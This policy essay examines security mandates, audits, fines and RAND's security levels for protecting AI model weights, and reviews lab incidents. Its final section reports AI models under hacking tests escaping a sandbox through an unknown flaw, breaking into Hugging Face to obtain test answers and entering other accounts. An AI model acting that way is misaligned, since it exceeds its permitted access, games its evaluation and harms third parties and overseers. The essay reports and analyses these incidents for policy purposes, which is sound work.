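Computer security standards go back to at least 1983, when the US Department of Defense published the Orange Book, a set of criteria for evaluating commercial products. According to *COMMAND* (2022), a proposal for security mandates that officials can measure, vendors never widely adopted the Orange Book. An international standard, the Common Criteria, has since replaced it, but complying with the new standard has become largely paperwork.

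*Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) examined whether a company could follow a security standard perfectly and still be insecure. Six researchers read three US standards line by line, covering federal tax information, payment cards and the electric grid, and found 148 problems. Four experts who worked with the standards then judged 49 of these. They confirmed 36 from experience, called 10 plausible and rejected three.

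Some of the problems came from outdated assumptions. The payment card standard relied on antivirus software alone to stop malicious programs, even though many breaches had shown this was not enough. The grid standard required companies to keep 90 days of event logs, but skilled intruders can stay in a network for years. A company could therefore discover a break-in after lawfully deleting the evidence of how it began.

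The payment card standard also gave companies a small reason not to install automated monitoring for unauthorised wireless devices. It called for extra checks on that monitoring, which only companies that used it could fail.

This method is limited because the researchers looked for weaknesses in the text of the standards and did not measure breaches. The grid expert also pointed out that other parts of the grid rules covered some of the gaps. When the researchers tried to get the standards fixed, the payment card body made one change they had recommended and considered others. The tax agency never gave more than automated replies to nine attempts to contact it over three months.

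A standard for AI developers would need someone to answer such messages. The yearly review in the FRONTIER Act bill would help, but if a researcher found that a required safeguard didn't work, the next review could be months away.

### Compliance on paper

Companies can also meet a good standard only at audit time. Stevens and colleagues describe companies that fix problems before an audit and then neglect security until the next one. A payment card assessor told them that companies often delay fixing known weaknesses, then assign one or two full-time employees to the work for 30 to 40 days before an inspection and finish just in time. For much of the year, such a company has the weaknesses that the standard was supposed to remove.

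Vague wording makes this easier. If a rule requires a safeguard only "when feasible," a company that finds the safeguard inconvenient can decide that it is not feasible. Seven of the 21 problems in the grid standard involved undefined terms such as "when feasible" or "unnecessary."

All this work takes staff time. One organisation that Stevens and colleagues worked with had assigned 10% of its workforce to compliance alone. Some of that effort surely improved security, but the staff who collect screenshots for an auditor would often otherwise be looking for intruders. Frontier developers can hire more people, but experienced security engineers are scarce, so hiring doesn't entirely solve the problem.

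### Checks by people the company pays

In September 2013, auditors certified that the US retailer Target met the payment card standard. Two months later, hackers got into its systems and took the details of 40 million cards.

In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) tested companies that check the security of online shops that take card payments. They built a shop with 35 deliberate flaws, 29 of which a scanner should have been able to detect from outside, and bought scans from six companies at prices from $250 to $2,995 a year. All six issued certificates while the shop still had major flaws. None of the approved vendors detected SQL injection, a common attack in which someone types database commands into a web form.

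Researchers scanned 1,203 online shops with their own tool and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification. The study covered only automated scans, but large merchants may also need a visit from an assessor, who could catch more flaws.

Companies choose the scanner, and they want a certificate. Vaas reported in *Security Experts* (2007) that experts were already complaining that merchants looked for the cheapest and easiest scanner.

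The best evidence on how to fix this comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired and paid private auditors to measure their emissions. The going price was often less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors had presumably not taken them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. In half of them, chosen at random, they changed four things:

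- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee that covered the work.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to do this. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so the contribution of each is unknown.

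Both Illinois's law and the FRONTIER Act let developers choose their auditors. Illinois could copy much of the Gujarat design cheaply, because it already divides its agency's costs among developers and could collect audit fees in the same way. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because only a few firms may be competent to audit a frontier developer. Officials could still repeat some of the auditors' checks.

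Audits can have some value even when the audited company pays for them. US companies must have their financial controls assessed under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an accounting law. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018) estimates that a negative assessment is associated with about 8.5% more breaches. The assessments therefore carried some information about security, even though computer security was a small part of the accountants' work.

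### Penalties and what they have to cover

A company has its own reasons to protect itself. Suppose a safeguard costs *C* a year and reduces the yearly chance of a breach by *d*. A breach would cost the company *L*. If officials catch companies without the safeguard with probability *p* and fine them *F*, it pays to install the safeguard when

*C* ≤ *d* × *L* + *p* × *F*.

Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year and lowers the annual chance of theft by two percentage points. If a theft would cost the developer $100 million, the safeguard saves the developer an average of $2 million a year, which is less than it costs. If the theft would also cost everyone else $900 million, the safeguard saves society as a whole an average of $20 million a year, so the developer should buy it. This gap between the developer's savings and society's is the main economic argument for a mandate.

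If the chance of getting caught is 50%, the fine must be at least $6 million to make up the missing $3 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The FRONTIER Act's maximum would reach $6 million after six days.

North American grid rules allow power companies to be fined up to $1 million per day. The grid's regulator fined Duke Energy $10 million for 127 violations between 2015 and 2018. That is about $79,000 per violation, so the maximum is a poor guide to what companies pay.

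Large fines can also discourage companies from looking for problems. The grid expert whom Stevens and colleagues consulted said that the regulator fines companies even for problems they report themselves. A company that installs extra monitoring may therefore find more violations and be fined for them. The expert proposed ending fines for self-reported problems. An AI law could waive fines for weaknesses that a developer finds and fixes promptly, while keeping the full penalty for those it hides.

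### How attackers and companies adjust

Attackers look for whatever the standard doesn't cover. Dutch thieves moved to older cars, and the grid expert worried about something similar with power stations. Smaller producers must follow fewer of the grid rules, and the rules are public, so an attacker can work out which protections a station probably lacks.

Companies also adjust to security standards. *Mandatory Standards and Organizational Information Security* (Lee, Geng and Raghunathan, 2016) presents a mathematical model of a company with two security controls, only one of which is covered by a standard. In the model, a stricter standard doesn't necessarily make the company more secure, because the company may change what it does about the other control.

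A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. An attacker tries to steal a company's data once a year and must get past both a login check and the company's monitoring. A theft costs the company $100 million. The login check fails 40% of the time. Basic monitoring fails 50% of the time. A dedicated monitoring team fails 20% of the time but costs $8 million a year. A stricter standard then requires a login check that fails only 20% of the time.

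| | Keep the monitoring team | Drop the monitoring team |
|---|---|---|
| Old login check | 8% risk of theft, total cost $16 million | 20% risk of theft, total cost $20 million |
| Stricter login check | 4% risk of theft, total cost $12 million | 10% risk of theft, total cost $10 million |

Total cost here means the expected loss plus the cost of the team. Under the old standard, the company keeps the team, and its risk is 8%. Under the stricter standard, the better login check makes the team less useful to the company, so the company saves money by dropping the team, and the risk rises to 10%.

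The problem is worse if compliance protects the company from lawsuits. If meeting the old standard cut the company's loss from a theft to $50 million, the company would drop the team even without a stricter login check, and the risk would be 20%. Lee and colleagues find that such protection weakens the link between the standard and actual security. Ohio adopted a law offering this protection in 2018. *NIST's Software UnStandards* (Choi, 2025) reports that the law shields businesses from liability for data breaches if they use appropriate controls, such as those in NIST's cybersecurity framework.

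The model doesn't show that standards usually backfire. In the example, the result would change if the cost of a breach fell by less or the monitoring team were cheaper. The model suggests that a rule covering only part of a developer's security should come with some liability for the rest. Lee and colleagues find that security is higher when the company bears a larger share of the damage.

A mandate can also concentrate risk. *Information Security Outsourcing with System Interdependency and Mandatory Security Requirement* (Hui, Hui and Yue, 2012) models companies that pay an outside provider to meet a standard. In the model, the requirement makes the provider work harder but also leads it to take on more clients, and a break-in at the provider could reach all of them.

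### Rules about controls, results and processes

A prescriptive rule requires a specific control, such as a car immobiliser. An outcome rule requires a result, such as keeping emissions below a limit or keeping out a specified kind of attacker. A management rule requires a process for finding and reducing risks. The Security Rule that US hospitals must follow under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, is mostly a management rule. It lets a hospital use any measures that reasonably and appropriately meet its standards and names no particular technology.

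| | Prescriptive rule | Outcome rule | Management rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example for AI | Everyone who can copy the weights must use a hardware key | Hired attackers with a set budget must fail to copy the weights | Assess the risk of theft every quarter and act on the findings |
| How officials check | Look at the access system | Run the test | Read the assessments and question staff |
| Typical failure | The control becomes obsolete | The result is hard to see before a disaster | The company produces documents and changes little |
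| Best when | The threat is stable and a good control exists | Someone can measure the result | Risks differ between companies, or nobody knows the right control |

Outcome rules seem the most suitable for a fast-changing technology because a company can change its methods without waiting for a new rule, but they require an outcome that can be measured. They work well for pollution, since an engineer can measure what comes out of a chimney. Nobody can measure the thefts that an AI developer would have suffered. A simulated attack is the nearest substitute, but a single attack reveals little. If a skilled attacker has a 20% chance of success on each attempt, the developer will pass one test 80% of the time and five independent tests about 33% of the time, while a real government could make hundreds of attempts.

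Prescriptive rules are underrated in AI policy. Hardware keys, complete logs and short access lists have been sensible requirements for years and will probably remain so even if models improve quickly. An official can check them in an afternoon. Prescriptive rules cause problems when they name a product or a configuration, as the payment card standard did with antivirus software.

A management rule is the realistic choice for newer dangers, such as a model breaking out of a test environment, because nobody knows enough to write a good list of controls for them, though it is the easiest kind of rule to satisfy with paperwork alone. Officials could replace parts of it with specific requirements as developers learn what works. A single law can use all three kinds of rule.

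### Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals are a good place to study security spending because detailed records exist of which security tools they bought and when they suffered breaches. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) uses data from 2005 to 2009 on 2,386 US healthcare organisations to compare proactive spending, made before any breach, with reactive spending, made in response to one. Its statistical model estimates how each factor affects the rate of breaches.

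Proactive security spending was associated with fewer breaches. When the analysis measured spending in money, each extra unit of proactive spending was associated with a 4% lower breach rate, while spending after a breach made no detectable difference. Johnson (2013) concluded in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* that hospitals could lower their security costs and protect patients better by acting early.

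Proactive spending helped less where the law put pressure on hospitals, with the 4% reduction per unit shrinking to about 1%. A likely reason, according to Temple University's class summary of the study, *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, is that hospitals under a mandate try to meet it instead of analysing their own threats.

The same table of results links the law itself to a much lower breach rate, so this finding doesn't show that mandates don't work. The rate was about 79% lower for a hospital that spent nothing on the security tools in the study. The law probably doesn't explain all of that difference, since places with and without one differ in many ways. But the results are consistent with a law that makes hospitals safer overall and reduces the effect of each extra dollar spent on security. The legal pressure also came at least partly from duties to disclose breaches, so the study is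 only indirect evidence about rules that require particular protections.

Differences in management also make it hard to compare voluntary with compulsory spending. A hospital that buys encryption before it is required to probably has managers who care about security and who will also train staff and install updates. A mandate can make a careless hospital buy the same software, but it can't easily make its managers care about security.

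An earlier study of 243 hospitals had more encouraging results for mandates. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) grouped hospitals by how mature their security operations were and found that compliance significantly improved security at immature hospitals but made no difference at mature ones. If AI is similar, a mandate would most help new developers that have grown faster than their security teams. The revenue threshold in the state laws may exempt these companies from the framework duties.

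A later and larger study, *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017), matched data on more than 5,000 hospitals with 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. Hospitals that used more security technologies, such as firewalls and encryption, had slightly more breaches.

Angst and colleagues think the explanation is that some hospitals build security into their daily work while others adopt it for show. They could not observe this directly. Their model sorted hospitals into two groups by how their chances of a breach changed over time. In one group, hospitals with more security technology had a growing risk, and in the other the risk stayed fairly flat. Hospitals in the first group tended to be older, smaller and for-profit, which fits the idea that they lacked the staff or the motive to do more than buy the software.

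The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks. The model used breaches to form the groups, so it is not surprising that one group had a worse record. Better detection could also explain part of the result, because a hospital with good monitoring discovers breaches that others miss. Still, *Where is IT in Information Security?*, which followed 260 US-listed companies for eight years, similarly concluded that security spending may not prevent breaches unless the company also pays broader attention to security.

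Security rules may work better alongside cooperation. Temple University's *Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure?* describes research by Sunil Wattal and colleagues on more than 3,000 hospitals from 2010 to 2015. Hospitals that joined a network for exchanging patient records became 35% less likely to suffer a breach and adopted more security tools. Breach risk fell more in states with security laws for these networks. This is some of the better evidence for mandates, because the researchers compared changes over time between hospitals that joined and those that did not.

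Waiting for an attack before improving defenses can sometimes be reasonable. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues prove in a mathematical model that a defender who learns from past attacks can do about as well as one who plans ahead. This approach makes sense for a shop that suffers many small frauds. An AI developer whose model weights have been copied can also learn from the theft, but the thief still has the weights.

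### The 92% figure from Britain

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organisations that use five basic controls, including keeping software up to date and limiting who has access to accounts. The National Cyber Security Centre reports that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than others. The figure comes from the provider of the free insurance included with the certificate. In the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister presented it as proof that the scheme works.

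The lower claim rate among certified organisations does not prove that the scheme prevents claims, because organisations choose whether to take part. In early 2024 about 31,000 held a certificate, fewer than 1% of the more than five million eligible, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. These were probably already more careful than the average business. If they would have made one claim per 100 organisations without the scheme, and the rest made 12.5 per 100, the scheme would seem to cut claims by 92% without preventing any.

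Selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since the controls block common attacks and only a very large gap in how careful the two groups are could produce such a number. But a legislator can't use the figure to predict what would happen if certification became compulsory for the other 99%.

The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* describes a case closer to a mandate. A large wealth management company asked its network of more than 2,800 independent businesses to get the scheme's higher certificate, and cyber incidents fell by around 80%. Selection bias is less of a concern here because the businesses had much less choice. But the document mentions no comparison group, and incidents might have fallen for other reasons, such as new software that the parent company supplied at the same time.

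### Why nobody has measured this for AI

No study has measured the effect of a security mandate on AI developers. Time alone won't change that, because there are few developers and serious incidents are rare, which also makes AI reporting rules hard to evaluate. Even among thousands of hospitals, only about 2% had a known breach in a typical year.

Secrecy also makes breaches hard to count. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* cites industry estimates suggesting that companies publicly report only 3% to 30% of breaches, and the best attackers may leave no trace. Researchers also disagree on how to count the breaches that are public. For 2005 to 2010, Kwon and Johnson counted 234 hospitals with at least one breach, while Angst and colleagues counted 515 from the same databases. The difference seems to come mainly from whether a breach at a hospital chain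 counts against every hospital in it. A breach at a cloud company that serves several AI developers would raise the same question.

A mandate that reduces thefts could even appear to increase them if it also improves detection. Suppose developers suffer ten thefts over some period and detect 30% of them, so three appear in the public record. A new rule then halves thefts to five and, by requiring better logs, raises detection to 80%. The public record now shows four, an increase of a third that opponents could cite against the rule.

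Simulated attacks would avoid some of these problems, because the testers know when they have succeeded. Officials could have testers attack five developers ten times each before a rule takes effect and again a year later. If the success rate fell from 60% to 30%, the change would be too large to attribute to chance, provided the attempts were reasonably independent. Researchers still couldn't be sure that the rule had caused the improvement, since developers might have tightened security anyway. The test would also provide little evidence of how well developers could stop attackers more skilled than the testers.

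## Theft of a model

A developer cannot revoke stolen model weights the way a bank can cancel a stolen card number. If the copy is on a foreign intelligence agency's servers, no court order or software update will delete or disable it. This is the main reason to put more effort into preventing model theft than into preventing most other breaches.

Proto Thema points out that the thief also escapes the safeguards a developer applies when it sells access to a model, such as screening customers' requests. The stolen model will still tend to refuse dangerous requests, as it was trained to do, but a thief with some expertise can weaken that tendency by training the model further.

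The developer may also never find out that its model was stolen, because copying leaves the original in place. RAND noted that most intrusions by the most advanced hacking groups last for years before being discovered. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The short list of known thefts is therefore only weak evidence that few have happened.

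### RAND's five levels

How much security a developer needs depends on who might attack it. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* introduced a scale of five security levels, each matched to a kind of attacker. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and asked experts how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each method. It then put each defence in the lowest level whose attacker could plausibly use the method it blocks. Eight of the methods were probably out of reach for criminals but feasible for states, so defences aimed only at those methods don't appear until level 4 or 5.

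Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same five attackers in their 2026 work on research secrets. The table lists the people, time and money behind the largest attack that a developer at each level should be able to withstand.

| Level | Attacker | Size of the attack | Typical measures | Effort and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Standard cloud security, two-step login, regular software updates | Little; mostly ordinary products |
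| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, hardware login keys, outside security reviews | Good practice applied everywhere, with no gaps |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Few people with access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, monitoring for insider threats | Noticeable limits on daily work; about a year for most of the urgent steps |
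| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, a ban on personal devices near the weights | Much less convenience and speed; may need changes to data centres |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely separate network, supervision of everyone who enters, protection equal to that for top-secret information | Impossible in 2024; perhaps five years of work, probably with government help |

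Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. The higher levels also need more independent layers of defence: two at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. If an attacker has a 20% chance of getting through each layer, and the layers are independent, the attacker gets through two layers one time in 25, four layers one time in 625, and eight layers about one time in 390,000. But real layers often share staff or suppliers, so one bribed administrator might defeat several at once.

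An attack at level 4 costs little compared with the value of the model it targets. If a model cost $1 billion to develop, a $10 million operation would need only slightly more than a 1% chance of success to pay for itself. RAND estimated that the top cyber-capable countries can each run more than 100 operations of this size a year. They also reuse tools and access, so later operations cost less.

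A single number can obscure gaps in a developer's security, though. RAND warned that extra spending on one kind of defence doesn't make up for a gap in another. A developer with excellent guards and encryption could still lose its model if someone left a poorly protected copy on another server. RAND also said that its lists were neither a complete standard nor compliance rules, so companies wouldn't know what to do if a statute simply required "level 4".

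The experts agreed on levels 1 and 2 but disagreed deeply about the highest levels. Some thought the level 3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted the number cut to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. Officials writing a security rule that sets a minimum would therefore have to pick a number on which the experts disagree.

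### What the top levels would change

One of the most useful measures at the upper levels is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If the weights fill two terabytes and the hardware lets out no more than 100 kilobytes a second, copying the whole model would take about 230 days of continuous transfer, which gives the developer plenty of time to notice.

The same connection could carry about 25,000 tokens of text a second, at roughly four bytes each. That is plenty for a research team but far too little for a popular chatbot, so a company with many customers would need many such connections or much faster ones. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about this measure. Some thought it would barely affect legitimate use, while others thought it was ineffective and harmful to the business.

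The limit also does not protect research secrets, because a five-kilobyte description of a new training technique would pass through the same connection in a twentieth of a second. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on compartments, in which each employee learns only what their work requires. They expect security to conflict with productivity more for secrets than for weights, because protecting secrets restricts ordinary conversations, documents and travel.

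*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a nonprofit task force, gives the most detailed account of level 5. Its acknowledgments include security officials at OpenAI and Anthropic. The draft would put model development on a network with no connection to the outside world. Smaller enclaves inside this network, each within one building, would hold the weights and run only approved, digitally signed code. Transfers between buildings that are too big for the limit on transfer speed would go on encrypted disks.

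This last requirement could make it impractical to train one model across several distant data centres. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question, along with whether encryption can protect long-distance links from the most capable states.

Selling a model seems incompatible with protecting it this way, since customers reach it over the internet. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers. Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a developer close to automating its AI research, whose best model is worth more as an in-house researcher than as a product. Such a company could keep that model offline and sell a weaker one, though it would have to resist the temptation to sell the better one.

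Some of the work has to start early because secure buildings take years to plan and construct, and chip makers need years to add protections to new designs. The protections on current AI chips have gaps. For example, commercial makers don't design them to withstand physical attacks on the hardware. The task force wants developers to prepare early enough that they can reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and can then switch it on within six months of deciding to. Its date roughly matches RAND's 2024 estimate of about five years.

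A developer may not be able to reach level 5 alone. Private companies can interview job applicants and their referees, but they can't run the background checks that governments do, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) goes further and argues that only government has the powers that level 5 needs. It adds that each extra layer costs much more than the one before, while most of the benefit goes to society instead of the company. This gap between private and public benefit justifies security mandates in general, and it widens at each level.

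### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Reuters, in a story carried by Daily Sabah, said the report relied on two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not independently verify it. The accounts don't identify who carried out the assessments or which measures were missing. According to *חשש בארה"ב*, an article by the Israeli outlet ynet, the report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

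An assessment by Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, supports the rating. She told the Financial Times that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Free Press Journal (2026). She called that level well below what a developer needs against a state as capable as China.

According to Free Press Journal's summary of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or government hackers using advanced techniques, and that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. RAND's level 3 is meant to stop insiders, including senior researchers, so Anthropic has probably not fully reached it. This makes the newspaper's anonymous claim fairly believable, at least for Anthropic.

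Neither company disputed the rating in the responses Proto Thema relayed. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic said it needed more investment to counter advanced state threats, and that protecting the most powerful models required government and industry to work together. According to ynet, a spokesperson also told the Financial Times that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work, and put strict limits on the use of its development computers.

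OpenAI had already tightened its security in 2025. Capacity Media's *OpenAI tightens security after DeepSeek copy claims* reported that the company had moved important technology onto offline computers, required fingerprint scans at office doors, and blocked internet connections by default. Staff could discuss some projects in shared offices only with colleagues cleared to know about them. Some of these measures resemble those in RAND's upper levels, but a company can have a few level 4 measures and still rate below level 3 overall because gaps at lower levels count against it.

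The higher levels could slow the development and improvement of models. Rosen told the Financial Times that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting what employees can see. Researchers would have to wait for approvals, would learn less from colleagues on other projects and couldn't just download a useful tool.

If such restrictions slowed a developer's research by 20%, after a year it would be about ten weeks behind where it would have been without them, and an unrestricted rival might overtake it. This makes it hard for one company to adopt the restrictions first. Anthropic gave a similar reason for changing its scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards it plans for more capable models. The old policy committed the company to reducing its own risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The new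 one cites a "collective action problem", since the overall risk depends on what several developers do.

A sceptic could call that a convenient excuse. Either way, a rule that binds every developer would largely remove it. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

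American rules don't bind Chinese developers, so slowing every American company might help the country most likely to steal from them. Whether it does depends on how big the slowdown is and how likely theft is, because a ten-week lead over a rival state has little value if that state can copy the finished model. This objection is stronger against level 5, which would disrupt research most, than against level 3, which is meant to stop ordinary criminals and the company's own staff.

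What a law can feasibly require also depends on the security level. The urgent steps RAND recommended in 2024 included keeping weights in fewer places, giving fewer people access and hiring outside teams to simulate attacks. RAND thought developers could complete most of them within about a year if they prioritized them. More than two years have passed, so a legal deadline for level 3 seems reasonable. A law that required level 5 immediately would in effect ban frontier models that customers reach over the internet. Officials could instead require developers to start now on the slow parts, such as buildings and chips, without yet imposing the daily restrictions.

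Rosen also recommends that the government give developers classified assessments of the threats they face, along with specialist help, which would make such a mandate easier to meet. A company can't sensibly prepare for an attacker whose methods only intelligence agencies know about.

### What a report can do after a theft

Reporting a theft of model weights can't undo the loss, but it can limit the damage. Only signatories to the EU's Code of Practice clearly have to report a theft that hasn't hurt anyone yet, though both federal reporting bills would add that duty. At least one developer that the duty would bind supports the idea. In June, a policy proposal from Anthropic (2026) listed unauthorised copying of weights as a critical safety incident in its own right.

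The most important use of a report is to warn governments about what an adversary can now do. The Financial Times article appeared just after US officials had revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed AI that could break certain encryption standards, according to Free Press Journal. The National Security Agency called the companies' discoveries a "significant threat", though officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. If a hostile state stole a model with such abilities, the government would want to replace vulnerable encryption much sooner, and could do so without knowing where the copy was.

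A theft can also ruin a plan that depends on limiting access to a model. Anthropic's decision to share Mythos with only a few companies, for example, helps only if hackers don't have the model. If hackers had stolen it, the companies with access would need to fix their software faster, and the case for withholding the model from other defenders would be weaker. If the developer tells no one about the theft, others will go on believing the weights are safe.

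Officials can also start a search. A developer can examine its own logs, but it can't demand records from a foreign hosting company or ask an intelligence agency whether it has seen the same group elsewhere. The search should start quickly because intruders delete traces and other companies may routinely delete old logs. The first report should usually go only to people who will investigate, because thieves who read in the news that the developer has noticed them may cover their tracks or move the copy.

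When one developer reports a theft, others can look for the same intruder. Suppose a group breaks into five developers through a shared supplier, one each month from January to May. If the first victim discovers its loss at the end of February and officials pass on the warning within a week, the last three developers can cut their connection to the supplier in time. If the first victim discovers nothing until December, the warning comes too late to prevent the thefts, but the other four may still find the intruder in their systems.

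The first victim in this example noticed the theft in February instead of December, so it hardly matters whether the law allows three days or seven for the report. Detection depends on logs and monitoring, which a security rule can require. Reports about a theft are therefore much more useful when the developer already has decent security.

The warning must also include usable details, such as the supplier's name or the signs of intrusion that investigators found. Developers already share some such information without a legal duty. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes people who misused its models, partly so that other developers can recognise similar patterns. But a company has much less reason to publicise how its own model was stolen, so a legal duty would help there.

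### Leaked weights: Meta and Mistral

RAND bases its count of irreversible leaks on two cases, one involving Meta and the other the French company Mistral. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a Mistral model.

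In both cases the company had handed over the file itself, so it depended on every recipient to keep it private. A rule requiring developers to keep the weights on their own servers and give outsiders access through an online service would probably have prevented both leaks. It would also have made some research harder, because certain experiments require the weights.

A reporting rule would have changed very little. Anyone could see that the models were online, and officials had no way to delete every copy. Meta later released more capable models for anyone to download, so it evidently didn't consider the first leak a disaster. A leak of a model that could find unknown flaws in banks' software would be much worse, and just as permanent.

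### Stolen secrets: OpenAI in 2023

In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work, and took details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that executives had told employees and the board about the breach in April 2023, but had not told the public or the FBI. The hacker had not stolen information about customers or partners, and the executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

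That belief may have been right, but a company is badly placed to judge it, since a government hacker would try to look like a private one. The FBI could have compared the intrusion with others it knew about, and other developers could have checked their own forums. Instead, outsiders did not know for about 15 months that someone had broken into one of the leading AI companies, while governments were first deciding how far to trust those companies' security.

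Today's reporting rules would probably not have changed this. The state laws' triggers don't cover stolen secrets, and the theft provisions in both federal bills cover only weights, which the hacker never reached. The EU's Code might apply if officials considered the intrusion a serious cybersecurity breach. A trigger covering the theft of important research secrets would have applied, though lawmakers would need to define "important" carefully so that companies don't have to file a report every time an employee takes a job at a rival.

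The state laws' security provisions wouldn't have helped either, because they protect only weights. Dividing the forum by project would have reduced the loss, since one break-in would then have exposed only one project. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend this kind of separation from level 2 of their scale for secrets, and stricter separation at higher levels. OpenAI's 2025 project rules were a step in that direction. Such rules make a forum less useful, because researchers often get ideas from other projects.

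### Unauthorised use: Mythos in 2026

According to The Next Web's later article *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the contractors who reached Anthropic's Mythos were a few workers at companies that label training data. They used a flaw to get an access key, then used models outside their assigned work. This access stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, which ran without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. The contractors took no weights or customer data.

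Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. A 72-hour or even 24-hour reporting deadline would have started after the tip and expired long after the access had ended. A report might still have helped other developers that used the same labelling companies, if officials had passed on a warning.

Security measures could have helped earlier. RAND's level 2 includes reviewing suppliers' security. Level 3 requires suppliers to be as secure as the developer and includes automated checks for unusual activity, which might have detected contractors using a model that had nothing to do with their jobs. The state laws require developers to protect weights only from being altered or copied, so they would probably not have required any of these measures.

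The contractors could use the model only while Anthropic kept the route open, so Anthropic could end the incident by closing it. If they had copied the weights, they could have kept using the model after the route was closed. But Mythos Preview had already been exposed for about two weeks before the 90-minute response began, and a better reporting rule could have shortened only those 90 minutes.

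## AI models that act outside the limits set for them

Models under test, as well as thieves, can breach a developer's security. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of the company's systems and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to attack it. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had also entered other organisations' systems, as far back as January.

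### What the companies disclosed, and when

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the incident, on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's internal network and spread over a weekend. The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face had found no tampering with public models and datasets, but it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data. It advised users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords for software, and reported the attack to law enforcement.

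Hugging Face did not yet know whose model was responsible. Its staff first asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack records, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Staff then ran a model with published weights on their own computers and got through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attacker was a combination of two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, which it had been testing for hacking ability. To measure the most they could do, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests and had left off the filters that normally block such activity. The test machines had no direct internet access and could only install software through an intermediary program inside OpenAI's network. The models exploited a previously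 unknown flaw in that program, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

More details came out in stages. On 28 July, OpenAI added that the unreleased model was a research prototype that it had never meant to sell and had deactivated. The models had also used publicly exposed login details to enter four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more accounts in other tests. By then Hugging Face had published its own 23-page report, and Fortune (2026) described heavy pressure on OpenAI to tell the rest of its side. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, along with an outside investigation by METR.

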